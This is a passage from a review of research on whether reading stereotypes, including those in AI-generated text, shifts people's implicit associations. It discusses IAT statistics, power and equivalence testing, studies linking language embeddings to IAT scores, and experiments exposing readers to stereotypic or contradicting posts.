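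Suppose scores fall by 0.10 when people take the test a second time, whatever they read in between. In a before-and-after study without a control group, stereotypic output that raised scores by 0.10 would then seem to have no effect, and neutral output would seem to reduce bias.

With a control group, practice affects both groups equally and cancels out when their scores are compared. The first test may still change how people respond to the treatment, by showing them what the researcher is interested in. Researchers can check for this by giving the first test to only some participants. In their smaller study, Lai and colleagues had a random third of participants skip it, and found no sign that it changed how well the treatments worked. But Forscher and colleagues found that instructions to suppress bias lowered scores by 1.07 standard deviations in studies with a first test and by 0.23 in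 studies without one. People who have already taken an IAT may be better at following such instructions.

Studies usually test people twice to gain precision, because each person serves as their own comparison. With the IAT, the gain is small. If r is the correlation between the two scores, the variance of the change is 2(1 − r) times the variance of a single score, so subtracting the first score reduces precision unless r is above .5. Lai and colleagues found correlations of about .25, which makes the variance of the change 1.5 times that of the second score alone. Adjusting for the first score by regression is better, and multiplies the variance by 1 − r², but at .25 that removes only 6%. On questions about racial preferences, where the correlation between sessions was .84, the same adjustment would remove about 70%. For an IAT, it usually makes more sense to test once, after the exposure,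 and spend the money on more participants.

### How many people an experiment needs

The standard formula for comparing two groups gives the number of people required in each:

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The estimate of d from two groups of n people each has a standard error of about √(2/n), and it is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that size, the result would be significant only half the time, because the estimate falls below the true value as often as above it. A true effect 0.84 standard errors larger would give a significant result 80% of the time, which is the conventional target. Setting d equal to the sum, 2.80 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula, which simplifies to 15.68 / d².

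| True effect (d) | Where an effect of this size appears | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | The strongest honest treatment in Lai and colleagues | 58 |
| 0.30 | A common planning value | 174 |
| 0.21 | Average for rehearsing an association, in Forscher and colleagues | 356 |
| 0.15 | Pairing faces with words, in Lai and colleagues | 697 |
| 0.13 | Lower end of the margin of error around the 0.21 | about 930 |

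Halving the effect size d quadruples the number of people needed, because the required sample size is proportional to 1/d². IAT scores typically have a standard deviation of about 0.40, so an effect of 0.30 corresponds to a gap of 0.12 on the D-score, and an effect of 0.13 corresponds to a gap of about 0.05.

Kiritchenko and colleagues had about 310 people in each of their four groups, enough to detect an effect of 0.22 with 80% probability. Splitting each group by gender raises the smallest detectable effect to 0.32, and splitting it again by age raises it to 0.45. Few brief exposures have effects that large, so a significant result in such a small subgroup is quite likely to be a fluke or an overestimate.

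### When no difference appears

Two studies by Lai and colleagues show that an experiment with too few people can miss a real effect. Both tested the same nine treatments, all of which had worked in earlier research. The first study had about 100 people per group and, by the researchers' own calculation, a 38% chance of detecting a typical effect at their strict 1% significance threshold. Five treatments had significant effects in that study, compared with eight in the second, which had more than 500 people per group. In one treatment, people played a simulated dodgeball game with fair-minded Black teammates against a cheating White team. Its effect was 0.26 in the first study, which was not significant, and 0.42 in the second.

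A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect. Suppose that readers of stereotypic output score 0.05 standard deviations above the neutral group, with 174 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.26, which includes both zero and 0.21, the average effect of rehearsing an association.

An equivalence test can support the claim that an effect is negligible. The researcher first names the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.20 in either direction, then tests two hypotheses, that the true effect is 0.20 or more and that it is −0.20 or less. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, the effect is too small to matter by that standard. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.20 and 0.20. With 174 people per group, the interval around an estimate of 0.05 runs from −0.13 to 0.23,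 so the study is inconclusive. With 930 per group, it runs from −0.03 to 0.13, and the researcher can say that the output had no effect large enough to matter on that measure. If the true effect is zero, a test with these limits needs about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

The limit is open to dispute, since a shift of 0.15 might matter a great deal if a billion people saw the output every week. Stating the limit in advance at least makes that disagreement explicit.

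### How far scores move, and for how long

Forscher and colleagues combined 492 experiments with 87,418 participants. Many of the experiments had no neutral group or compared several treatments at once, so the researchers used network meta-analysis, which can estimate how A compares with B from studies that compare each with C. Reading stereotypic output comes closest to what they call directly strengthening an association, as when people look at pictures of admired White people and disliked Black people before a race IAT.

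These procedures raised implicit scores by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.28. Procedures that directly weakened an association lowered scores by 0.23. The rise was 0.25 in studies that used an IAT and 0.08 in studies that used other implicit measures. Someone planning an exposure experiment should probably expect an effect of 0.20 or less, since small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign of missing null results.

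The true effects also varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.31. That is larger than the average effect, so some procedures of this type may do nothing or have the opposite effect. Four in five samples consisted entirely of university students, and only 3% of samples went through a procedure that lasted more than one session. The meta-analysis therefore offers little guidance on the effects of years of daily search results.

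Stated opinions changed less than implicit scores, and behaviour hardly changed. Procedures that directly weakened an association changed behaviour by 0.10. Threats to people's sense of self, such as the prospect of confirming a negative stereotype, changed behaviour by 0.39 in six studies but barely changed implicit scores.

If changed associations cause changed behaviour, then procedures that shift scores should alter behaviour through that shift. Forscher and colleagues found no evidence of this in the 63 samples with suitable data. They offer several explanations, including that the tests may be too noisy to reveal a real link. The most radical is that an implicit association is a kind of scar, left by things that often occur together in a person's surroundings, and has little causal effect of its own.

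The scar idea does not fit every result. In experiments with more than 600 people each, Smith, Ratliff and Nosek randomly attributed new policy proposals to Democrats or Republicans. Implicit attitudes to the proposals accounted for the effect of this attribution on stated attitudes, both immediately and five days later. The meta-analysis left such work out because it covered only associations that people already had. Most stereotypes in machine output are old ones, so the discouraging result of the meta-analysis is more relevant here than the result of these experiments.

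Lai and colleagues' finding that no treatment had a lasting effect is strong evidence, because their second study was large enough to make a null result informative. Their 6,321 participants were non-Black students. The most effective treatment that did not involve faking the test was a story in which a White man attacks the reader and a Black man rescues them, which lowered scores by 0.52 standard deviations. The treatment most like scrolling through generated pictures showed 20 Black faces with pleasant words and 20 White faces with unpleasant ones, for a second each, and lowered scores by 0.15 standard deviations.

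When participants returned, after two to three days on average, the nine effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.12. For six of them, the whole 95% interval lay within 0.20 of zero, so these six would pass the equivalence test described above. People who returned sooner showed no more lasting change than people who returned later, which suggests that the effects disappeared within about a day.

All of these treatments countered the stereotypes of the surrounding culture. A stereotypic output matches those stereotypes, so its effect might fade more slowly, but Lai and colleagues did not test that.

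In the ninth treatment, a sham, Lai and colleagues told people how to cheat on the test by slowing down on one pairing and speeding up on the other. Scores fell by 1.03 standard deviations, twice as much as after the rescue story, so a changed score need not mean a changed association. Several of the genuine treatments also ended by telling people to think "Black = Good" during the test, so part of their effect may have come from people following that instruction. The risk that people change their scores deliberately is the best argument for using a cover story in exposure research.

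### The dispute over what the IAT measures

Critics of the IAT question its reliability. The Replication Index blog post *defund implicit bias research* (2020) cites a correlation of about .4 between two tests taken within hours of each other, and correlations of .22 to .30 that Lai and colleagues found over days. It concludes that most of the variation in scores is measurement error. Lai and colleagues point out that their treatments and shortened test may have lowered the correlations they found, but even .4 is poor for a test of individuals.

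In an experiment that compares two groups, random error leaves the group averages unbiased but increases the number of participants needed. It inflates the standard deviation, which multiplies d by the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of .40, an effect of 0.30 on people's true associations would appear as 0.19, and the researcher would need about 435 people per group instead of 174.

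The other complaint is that scores barely predict what people do. In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues reported an average correlation of .274 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements and physiological responses, across 122 reports. In 2013, Oswald and colleagues found .148 for race and ethnicity alone. Greenwald (2015) replied that most of the gap arose because Oswald's team had included many correlations that there was no theoretical reason to expect, while the comparable figure for racial attitudes in the 2009 review was .236. This is a fair point about the average, but leaving out unexpected correlations also makes it easier to find the expected ones.

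Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, combined 217 reports with 36,071 participants. After correcting for measurement error, they found that implicit scores predicted behaviour with a weight of .14 when controlling for stated attitudes, and stated attitudes had a weight of .11 when controlling for implicit scores. They had to estimate the reliability of most of the tests, because only a fifth of the studies reported it for the implicit measure. They expect the true correlation between implicit scores and behaviour in any one study to fall between −.14 and .32.

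Both critics and defenders of the test can use this result. Replication Index's *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT* (2019) challenges the defenders' reading and recalls the conclusion of Oswald's team that the test "provides no more insight than explicit measures of bias". The weight of .14 contradicts that conclusion if one accepts the estimated reliabilities, but it is small. Kurdi and colleagues respond that study quality matters. The correlation averaged .37 in 13 samples that used a standard IAT, came from studies designed to examine its link with behaviour, and measured behaviour that matched the test, compared with .02 in six samples that did badly on these points. This is promising, but the 13 samples were selected on several features at once, and a large preregistered study with those features is needed to confirm the finding. Most of the studies they reviewed were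 much too small.

In a recent reply, *Making the Implicit Explicit*, the economists Stephanie Owen and Derek Rury (2026) treat the IAT as a noisy measure of a real trait and cite studies from workplaces and schools. In one, workers who happened to be scheduled under more biased managers were absent more and performed worse. In another, girls in Italian middle schools did worse in mathematics under teachers with stronger gender stereotypes.

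These studies are better evidence than a laboratory correlation because the workers and pupils did not choose their managers and teachers. But chance decided only who worked for which manager. Nobody altered the managers' associations, and managers with high scores may differ from others in ways the IAT does not capture. A score can therefore help predict how a person treats others while a brief change in that score predicts nothing, which is roughly what the work of Kurdi and colleagues and of Forscher and colleagues together suggests.

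### When people learn their own result

Owen and Rury also tested how receiving an IAT result affects people. In autumn 2024, they recruited 876 undergraduates at a large, selective public university in the American Midwest. The students answered a survey and then followed a link to an IAT that paired men and women with the humanities or with STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). At the end, 418 students chosen at random were due to see their result, such as a "moderate automatic association" of men with STEM, and a note that knowing about it might help them choose their courses more objectively. The other 458 were due to see only a thank-you message. The researchers emailed the result again in November, just before students registered for spring courses, and then looked up which courses they took.

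The researchers had hoped that feedback would weaken the stereotype's influence, but men's choices moved towards the stereotype. Men in the feedback group were 8.6 percentage points more likely to take a STEM course the next term, and took 1.4 more credits. The share of women and non-binary students taking any STEM course fell by 5.4 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, feedback decreased STEM outcomes among women, which is a stronger claim than the overall result supports. The clearest decline, 17.6 points, was among Black, Hispanic and Native women and non-binary students, but this was one of several subgroup comparisons.

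The effects did not depend on which result a student received. Owen and Rury infer that the reminder of the stereotype caused them, possibly by making some women feel that they did not belong in STEM. In other experiments they describe, feedback had different effects. Italian teachers who learned that they had an implicit bias against immigrant children graded those children more fairly. Italian schoolgirls who learned that they associated STEM with men said they were more interested in it, though that study had only 252 pupils in its main analysis.

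At the end of term, the students could take the IAT again. Men in the feedback group scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than other men, so their associations looked less stereotypic while the men as a whole were taking more STEM courses. Only 287 students took both tests, and men who had received feedback were less likely to return, so the difference may partly reflect who came back. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a falling IAT score shows that behaviour is improving.

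Both groups had taken the same test, so the experiment isolates the effect of the feedback. To find out whether the test alone changes people, researchers need a group that skips it, as in the smaller study by Lai and colleagues. Taking the test could also affect the outcome being studied if the test comes first, as in a hiring experiment that placed an IAT before the task. Many public versions of the IAT show people their result as soon as they finish. A researcher who plans a follow-up should switch that screen off and save the explanation until after the last measurement.

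## Correlations between people's associations and the language around them

In the experiments described so far, people were exposed to a stereotype for minutes, whereas someone who grows up speaking a language hears and reads its stereotypes for decades. Researchers can't randomly assign people a native language, but they can measure how strongly different bodies of text link women with family and check whether people exposed to text with stronger links have higher IAT scores. If people learn stereotypes from language, the two measures should correlate, but they should also correlate if people simply write down the stereotypes they already hold.

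### Scoring an association in text

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used ready-made vectors of 300 numbers each, built from about 840 billion words of web text. They compared pairs of words by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

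For the gender-career test, each name w gets a score, and the scores combine into an effect size:

s(w) = mean similarity of w to the career words − mean similarity of w to the family words

d = (mean s of male names − mean s of female names) / SD of s across all the names

Suppose the name "John" has an average similarity of 0.25 to the career words and 0.20 to the family words, so its score is +0.05. If the male names average +0.04, the female names average −0.06, and the standard deviation across all the names is 0.06, then d is 0.10 / 0.06, or about 1.7. d can't go above 2, for the same reason the D-score can't.

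A permutation test then measures how often chance would produce such a gap. Sixteen names can be divided into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways, and the p-value is the share of those divisions that give a larger gap than the real one.

Caliskan and colleagues applied this method to eight published IATs, using the original word lists with a few rare names removed. In all eight, the associations in the text went in the same direction as those people showed.

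| Test | Effect among people (d) | Effect in text (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names, pleasantness | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts, male and female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
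| Mental and physical disease, temporary and permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasantness | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The effects in people and in text have the same direction but do not match in size. The gender-career effect is the smallest of the eight among people and the largest in the text, and the correlation between the two columns across the eight tests is about −.14. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly, because the standard deviation describes variation between people in the first column and variation between words in the second. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), likens the text score to an average over everyone who wrote the text, which hides how the writers differ. The text scores may also be too high in general.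 According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the method systematically overestimates bias.

In a larger comparison, *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, Bhatia and Walasek (2023) tested how well text predicts the size of an effect, using about 200,000 responses to 95 IATs on topics ranging from dogs and cats to astrology and science. The text score explained 13% of the variation in average D-scores between topics. They then fitted a model that predicts people's ratings of how pleasant words are from the words' vectors, and used it to estimate the pleasantness of each topic. These estimates explained 26%. One of the model's errors was to predict a preference for Pepsi over Coke, probably because "coke" is also a drug and a fuel.

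The model related reliably to only three of eleven explicit measures. The best predicted, at 13%, was what participants thought their culture felt about the two topics. Text therefore seems to reflect what people know of their culture's attitudes better than the feelings they report as their own. Devine drew a similar distinction between knowing a stereotype and believing it. However, these 95 tests measured liking, and the results may differ for stereotypes.

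### Speakers of 25 languages

Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared gender-career associations across languages. They took scores for 657,335 people in 39 countries from Project Implicit, the public website that hosts the IAT, and matched each country with its most widely spoken language. Native speakers translated the career and family words, and words such as "man" and "woman", for nearly all the languages. Lewis and Lupyan then computed the gender-career association from embeddings of each language's Wikipedia and of its film and television subtitles. To check the method, they compared the embeddings' gender scores for 4,671 English words with people's ratings of those words from feminine to masculine, and found a correlation of about .6.

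In every country, people on average linked men with careers and women with family. After adjustment for age, gender and the order of the test, average scores were higher in countries whose language had a stronger association of this kind. The correlation was .48 across 25 languages for Wikipedia text and .50 across 20 languages for subtitles. With so few languages, the 95% interval for the Wikipedia correlation is wide, from .11 to .74. The associations in Wikipedia and subtitles did not correlate reliably with how strongly people said they associated careers and family with each gender.

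Although the correlation is about .5, the adjusted country averages varied little. Their standard deviation on the D-score was only 0.03, compared with about 0.36 between individuals in the sample. Moving from a language one standard deviation below average to one a standard deviation above it would be associated with a rise of about 0.03 in D, or 0.08 of the standard deviation between individuals. For the invented participant whose score of 0.35 came from gaps of 100 and 60 milliseconds, that is six or seven milliseconds.

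This correlation is probably an underestimate, because everyone took the test in English, a second language for many, and visitors to an American website are not typical of their countries. More importantly, everyone in the sample lived with the stereotype, so the comparison shows what goes along with a somewhat stronger association in the language, but shows little about the effect of the stereotype being present in language at all.

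In a preregistered follow-up, Lewis and Lupyan compared British and American English on 31 IATs. Associations that were stronger in American than in British text also tended to be stronger in American than in British participants, and vice versa. The two differences correlated at .3. British participants took only 1,522 of the 27,045 tests, about 49 per topic, so their averages must have been noisy.

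Lewis and Lupyan's best argument that language contributes to people's implicit associations concerns grammar. Some languages have separate words for a man and a woman in the same job, as English does with "waiter" and "waitress". These forms change slowly and don't depend on what a writer thinks. A Finnish article arguing that men should not be nurses would still use a gender-neutral word for "nurse", while a Spanish article encouraging men to become nurses would have to use a gendered one. Lewis and Lupyan counted how many of 20 occupations had separate forms in each language, and found that the proportion correlated with implicit scores at .57.

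However, speakers of the 12 languages with grammatical gender scored no differently from speakers of the other 13, although grammatical gender is the more pervasive feature. The 25 languages also come from only eight families, so they are not 25 independent cases. Danish, Swedish and Norwegian, for example, share much of their vocabulary and history.

Countries with older populations also had higher implicit scores, with a correlation of .61, even though Lewis and Lupyan had already adjusted for each participant's age. Richer countries' languages had stronger gender-career associations (.58). When Lewis and Lupyan re-analysed Wikipedia using only articles originally written in each language, not translations, the correlation between the text's associations and implicit scores was .60. What people in a country choose to write about therefore seems to matter, and that reflects the society as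 much as its language.

In a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, Lupyan said that the relationship persists under various controls and "does suggest a causal influence". Lewis called for longitudinal and experimental work, which is the safer position given the rival explanations.

### Predicting response times with 675 model variants

Caliskan and colleagues used one main embedding, and different embeddings can produce different results. In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues (2026) compared 25 language models, in 675 variants, with the gender-career IAT results of 802,070 people in Britain and the United States. The models ranged from simple counts of which words occur together to versions of Llama and Mistral, two families of large language models. The variants differed in their training text, the number of neighbouring words counted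 as context, and the method of calculating distance between words.

Porshnev and colleagues averaged response times for each pairing of words under the stereotypic and counter-stereotypic arrangements, rather than predicting each person's D-score. They then tested whether people respond faster to words that lie closer together in a model. Their baseline model used country, word frequency, and number of letters and syllables, since long or rare words take longer to read. They added the distances from one variant at a time to this baseline.

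The best variant, a version of Llama 2, had a correlation of .659 with response times. The large language models averaged .46 and the three older families about .2. The paper reports that 48% of all variants improved significantly on the baseline, but its figures for each of the four families are all lower. About three in ten variants passed every robustness check in both halves of the sample. The halves agreed almost perfectly, which is unsurprising with about 400,000 people in each. This agreement shows that the averages are stable, but not that the result would hold for other words.

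Larger models were not always better. By a second criterion, how much information a variant adds to the baseline, the best model was a small 100-dimensional embedding trained on 200 million words of British television subtitles. Among the models the researchers trained themselves, those trained on subtitles also did better on average than those trained on two billion words of web pages. Porshnev and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the text. Subtitles are also closer to speech, so they may better represent the language people hear, which would fit the idea that exposure matters.

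The reported correlations are absolute values, so the high figure for the large models does not show the direction of the relationship. For most of the older models, greater distance went with slower responses, as expected. For the large language models, and for the embedding that Caliskan and colleagues made famous, greater distance went with faster responses. Porshnev and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises because the test mixes personal names with ordinary nouns. People sort names faster than nouns, and the large models place names at smaller distances. As described, that difference should produce the expected direction, so the reversal remains unexplained. The difference does suggest that some of the large models' high correlation comes from distinguishing names such as "Rebecca" from nouns such as "salary", which has nothing to do with stereotypes.

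Distances between single words can also mislead. In one of the embeddings, "business" is closer to "family" than to "career", probably because people often write "family business". A model can therefore predict response times for these words and still be a poor measure of the stereotype. The correlation is also calculated across words rather than people, so it can't show whether people who read more stereotypic text have stronger associations.

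### Text that the participants had not read

Wang and colleagues first measured associations with AI in text, using word embeddings and 30 language models that fill in blanks. With the language models, they compared how probable "artificial intelligence" was as the missing phrase in sentences such as "The ___ is warm" and "The ___ is cold". Both methods linked AI more with men than women, and likewise with young, rich and white people. The combined effects ranged from 0.15 for age to 0.36 for race. They then tested people with the single-category IATs described earlier, which showed associations in the same direction for gender, age, wealth and race.

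The embeddings linked AI with warmth, as did the 99 people in a separate experiment, but the blank-filling models linked it with coldness. If Wang and colleagues had used only the blank-filling models, they would have wrongly concluded that people link AI with coldness, so text-based results are worth checking with human participants.

The analysed text was all in English, and the participants were all in China. Some may read English, but most of what they had read about AI was presumably in Chinese. The match is therefore not good evidence that this text gave them the association. Chinese text may contain the same association, or people in both countries may have noticed that well-known AI developers are mostly men. Wang and colleagues say that their results do not show causation.

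*Echoes of Culture* (Charlesworth and Cunningham, 2024) provides a stronger example. It compares the attitudes of English-speaking participants with embeddings of contemporary English, of 200 years of English books, and of 53 other languages. Contemporary English text correlated with implicit attitudes but not explicit ones. The correlations with implicit attitudes were also strong across the 200 years of books and in most of the other languages. Few Americans have read much from the 1820s, and hardly any can read more than one or two of those 53 languages. Attitudes can evidently correlate strongly with text that participants have never read, so a correlation with text they have read is weak evidence that reading it had any effect.

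### Three explanations for one correlation

Language might teach people to associate women with family, or people who already make that association might write more sentences that express it. Text and minds might also both reflect something else, such as who does which jobs. Consistent with this last possibility, Caliskan and colleagues found that the gender association of 50 occupation words in web text correlated at .90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. People could learn much the same pattern without reading, by seeing who works in hospitals and on building sites.

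The explanations are compatible, and each probably holds to some extent. Evidence from children gives the first some support. Charlesworth et al. (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, found gender stereotypes consistently across more than 65 million words of child and adult language. Four-year-olds don't write the books that adults read to them, so the stereotypes in those books can't come from them. But they also grow up watching their parents, who may divide the housework along the same lines.

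Caliskan and colleagues propose that researchers rule out transmission through language before turning to more complicated explanations of prejudice. This gives language too much priority, since direct observation of who does what is an equally simple explanation. Any correlation between using a technology and holding a view, including the link between image generators and sexist opinions, likewise has more than one possible explanation.

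Some text produced since chatbots became common was generated by models trained on earlier text, so a stereotype can become more frequent in writing without any change in what people think.

### Designs that would tell them apart

Lewis and Lupyan suggest three kinds of study, one of which follows text and IAT scores over time to see which changes first. This is feasible because Project Implicit has scores going back to 2005. If associations in text weakened in one year and IAT scores fell two years later, it would seem less likely that people's associations shape the text. A common cause could still produce this order, because newspapers may report a change in the workforce before most people notice it.

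A second design tests bilingual people in both languages. Each person's upbringing, job and country are the same in both tests, so a higher score in the language with the stronger association would be evidence against the view that language merely reflects society. The researcher would need to randomise the order of the languages, because scores fall on a second test. Even a clear result would leave open whether the language had taught the association (the pairing account) or only brought it to mind (the accessibility account).

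In the third design, researchers would randomly assign people to read passages that contain the same facts but pair women with careers at different rates, and then give everyone the same IAT. Neither the readers' earlier associations nor their society could then explain a difference in scores. To come closer to real exposure, researchers could alter the wording of participants' own chatbot answers for several weeks, give a third group a neutral version, and test everyone again a month after the changes stop.

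Such a study would need about 2,450 people per group (15.68 / 0.08²) if it produced a difference of about 0.08 in Cohen's d, similar to the difference between languages one standard deviation above and below the average.

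## Experiments that test people after they read stereotypes in text

Experiments on stereotypes in text have lasted minutes rather than weeks. Kiritchenko and colleagues came closest to testing whether reading a stereotype strengthens it. They recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After they excluded anyone who misread the instructions, could not recall the reading or pressed the keys too fast, 1,247 people remained. Each participant read ten short exchanges in the style of social media, each with a post and a reply, and then took the gender-career IAT. The session took about 17 minutes.

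Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. The control group read ten exchanges about neutral subjects such as hiking and pets. The stereotype group read five neutral exchanges and five in which the post insulted women and the reply took no side. One of the insulting posts was "C'mon, women are just bad at science", and the other four called women emotionally unstable, unassertive, dependent and bad at driving.

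The last two groups read the same five insults, each with a reply that contradicted it. In the counterfacts group, the reply gave a contrary fact, such as that women earn about half of all bachelor's degrees in science and engineering. In the broadening universals group, the reply pointed out that anyone can have the trait, for example that people of every gender can be emotionally unstable. The researchers chose these two strategies because raters in an earlier study had thought them the most promising. ChatGPT wrote the replies for all four groups, and the researchers did not check whether the facts were true.

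### No difference between the four groups

Average IAT scores did not differ significantly between any groups. People who read contradicting replies scored the same as the others or slightly lower, and a pilot study with 184 people showed a similar trend. Agreement with statements about women, measured with sliders, did not differ significantly either.

Forscher and colleagues found that rehearsing an association raised scores by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in older laboratory studies. If reading five stereotypes raised scores by the same amount, a study of this size would detect the rise about three times in four. It would detect a rise of 0.10 only about one time in four. The null result is therefore fair evidence against an effect as large as 0.21, but very weak evidence against a smaller one.

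The test was also a poor match for the text participants read. None of the five insults mentions home or family, and only the one about dependence comes near the subject of careers. Kiritchenko and colleagues picked the gender-career IAT as the version closest to the stereotypes in their study, but someone who came away linking women with bad driving could have scored the same as before. The agreement questions had the same problem, since none concerned driving, assertiveness or emotional stability. The test best matched the reading in the counterfacts group, where one reply described women as 47% of the American workforce and as breadwinners in most households, so this group's scores should have been the most likely to fall.

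Agreement with stereotypes was lowest among people who had read the insults without any contradiction, on both the sliders and the list method. Kiritchenko and colleagues suggest that readers see an obviously sexist post as unfair and so suppress their own stereotypes when they answer. This fits Devine's account of deliberate correction, and the posts were crude enough to provoke it. But the slider differences were tiny, and the list method is too imprecise to compare groups of this size. If the explanation is right, a politely worded stereotype in a chatbot's answer might not provoke the same correction.

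### Opposite patterns by age and sex

The researchers then split participants at age 35, near the median of 37. Among older people, those who had read counterfacts had lower IAT scores than the control group. Among younger people, the control group had the lowest scores and the counterfacts group had the highest. This pattern was strongest in younger women. The paper gives p-values for five comparisons between the counterfacts group and the control group.

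| Participants | Counterfacts group compared with control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All men | Lower | 0.08 |
| Everyone over 35 | Lower | 0.01 |
| Women over 35 | Lower | 0.03 |
| Men over 35 | Lower | 0.08 |
| Women of 35 or under | Higher | 0.09 |

Kiritchenko and colleagues call all five differences significant, although three miss the usual 5% threshold. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons. Comparing three treatments with the control group in the whole sample, in each sex, in each age group and in each combination of sex and age makes 27 comparisons. At a 10% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three significant results. Correcting only for the six comparisons by age would lower the threshold to 0.8%, and even the result for everyone over 35 just misses that.

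The rows of the table also overlap. Men over 35 contribute to three of them, so much of the table reflects one result. A similar problem affects the claim that any exposure to stereotypes, contradicted or not, raised the scores of younger people. All three treatments were compared with the same control group, so if the younger people in that group happened to score low, all three would appear to raise scores.

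The strongest evidence for a real difference would come from directly testing whether counterfacts affected younger and older women differently. The paper doesn't report this test, but its p-values allow a rough version. They correspond to a rise of about 1.7 standard errors in younger women and a fall of about 2.2 in older women. If both estimates are equally precise, the gap between them is about 2.7 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.006, lower than any in the table. However, the data allow a dozen contrasts of this kind, and multiplying the p-value by twelve to correct for this raises it to about 0.07.

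The reversal is worth testing again, but it doesn't justify the paper's recommendation to design different messages for different ages. The estimated rise among younger women was about 0.28 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect that size would take about 200 younger women per group, and this study had roughly 70.

Kiritchenko and colleagues also see an encouraging sign of social change in the control group, where younger people averaged 0.44 on the IAT and older people 0.51. That difference could easily be due to chance too (p = 0.12).

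### Replies that readers thought were effective

People in the two groups that read contradicting replies also rated those replies from 0 to 100. Broadening universals averaged 63 for effectiveness in challenging gender stereotypes, and counterfacts averaged 64. People enjoyed both about equally, but neither kind of reply produced a detectable change in associations or agreement. Earlier research on automatic replies to stereotypes had mostly asked raters which replies seemed convincing, so this result casts doubt on how much can be learned from such ratings.

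The paper also reports that people's effectiveness ratings did not correlate with their IAT scores (−0.02). This is weaker evidence, because each person took the IAT only once. Someone whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.50 after reading the replies would still have a high score, and the researchers could not have detected the fall. The rating question was also about challenging stereotypes in general, so readers may have been thinking of the effect on other people.

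Ratings of the replies did correlate with stated agreement with the stereotypes, at −0.28. People who agreed more, whom the replies were meant to persuade, thought the replies less effective and enjoyed them less. Women rated the replies higher than men did.

To find out whether people would choose to read such replies, the researchers asked each participant for the smallest bonus they would accept to read ten more such exchanges. A computer then drew a random amount up to two dollars, and participants read the exchanges and received that amount if it was at least what they had asked for. They had nothing to gain by misstating their minimum, since it affected only whether they were paid, not how much. In the main study, people asked for more to read contradictions than to read neutral or stereotypic exchanges, but in the pilot they asked for less to read broadening universals than uncontradicted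 stereotypes. The bids were also unrelated to enjoyment. The researchers suspect that many people misunderstood the procedure, and they treat the result as inconclusive.

### Stereotypes from people and stereotypes from machines

All the stereotypes in this experiment appeared as posts by people, with hashtags. ChatGPT either contradicted them or stayed neutral. The study therefore tests ChatGPT as a corrector of stereotypes and provides little evidence about a chatbot that repeats them.

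Whether it matters who seems to have written a stereotype depends on how exposure works. On the pairing account, the words "women" and "bad at science" should have the same effect whoever seems to have written them. The source could matter on the accepted-claim account, because a rude stranger has little credibility and a chatbot that calmly makes the same claim in answer to the reader's own question may have much more. An experimenter could test this by showing the same sentences to one group as a stranger's posts and to another as a chatbot's answers, and comparing both with a neutral group.

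No other published experiment appears to have given people an implicit test after they read text from a language model. Sim and colleagues showed people pictures, and the text group in an image search experiment read ordinary search results. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) tested a biased writing assistant but measured essay wording and career choices.

The closest comparison uses articles written by journalists. Müller, Ludwig and Freudenthaler (2026), in *Priming Effects of Emotion-Based Group Stigmatization in the News*, had 2,139 adults in Germany each read one of 638 real news articles that mentioned Turks or Greeks. Software had scored each article by whether words near the group's name suggested fear, such as "crime", or admiration, such as "successful". A word's weight in the score halved with every 23 words between it and the name. Many articles mentioned the group only in passing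 or in connection with routine political, economic or cultural events, so their associations were much subtler than those in a post calling women unstable.

After reading, participants took an IAT that paired Turkish or Greek names and German names with good or bad words. Müller and colleagues converted the results into D-scores by a method that sets no upper or lower limit, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.90. Each one-point rise in an article's score towards admiration changed the D-score by 0.02, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.09. The top of the interval is only about 0.05 standard deviations, so this null result is much firmer than the one for gender stereotypes.

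Müller and colleagues did find an effect on stated opinion. When people rated the group on traits such as competence and warmth, a one-point rise in the article's score made the ratings 0.67 points more favourable on a scale of about 100. They consider this effect more than trivial, but it is well below the 0.1 standard deviations, or about 2.2 points on this scale, that they had set as the smallest effect of interest. The article mattered much less than the opinions participants already held, as they rated Greeks about 11 points more favourably than Turks whatever the article was like.

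Text from a language model can still change stated beliefs under other conditions. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them to discuss it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it, or to one of two control conditions. The conversation substantially reduced their belief. These participants already endorsed the theory, whereas average agreement in the gender study was only 17 out of 100, which left the replies little room to lower it. They also discussed a theory they had chosen themselves, rather than reading five prepared replies to strangers as participants in the gender study did.

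### Readers who belong to the stereotyped group

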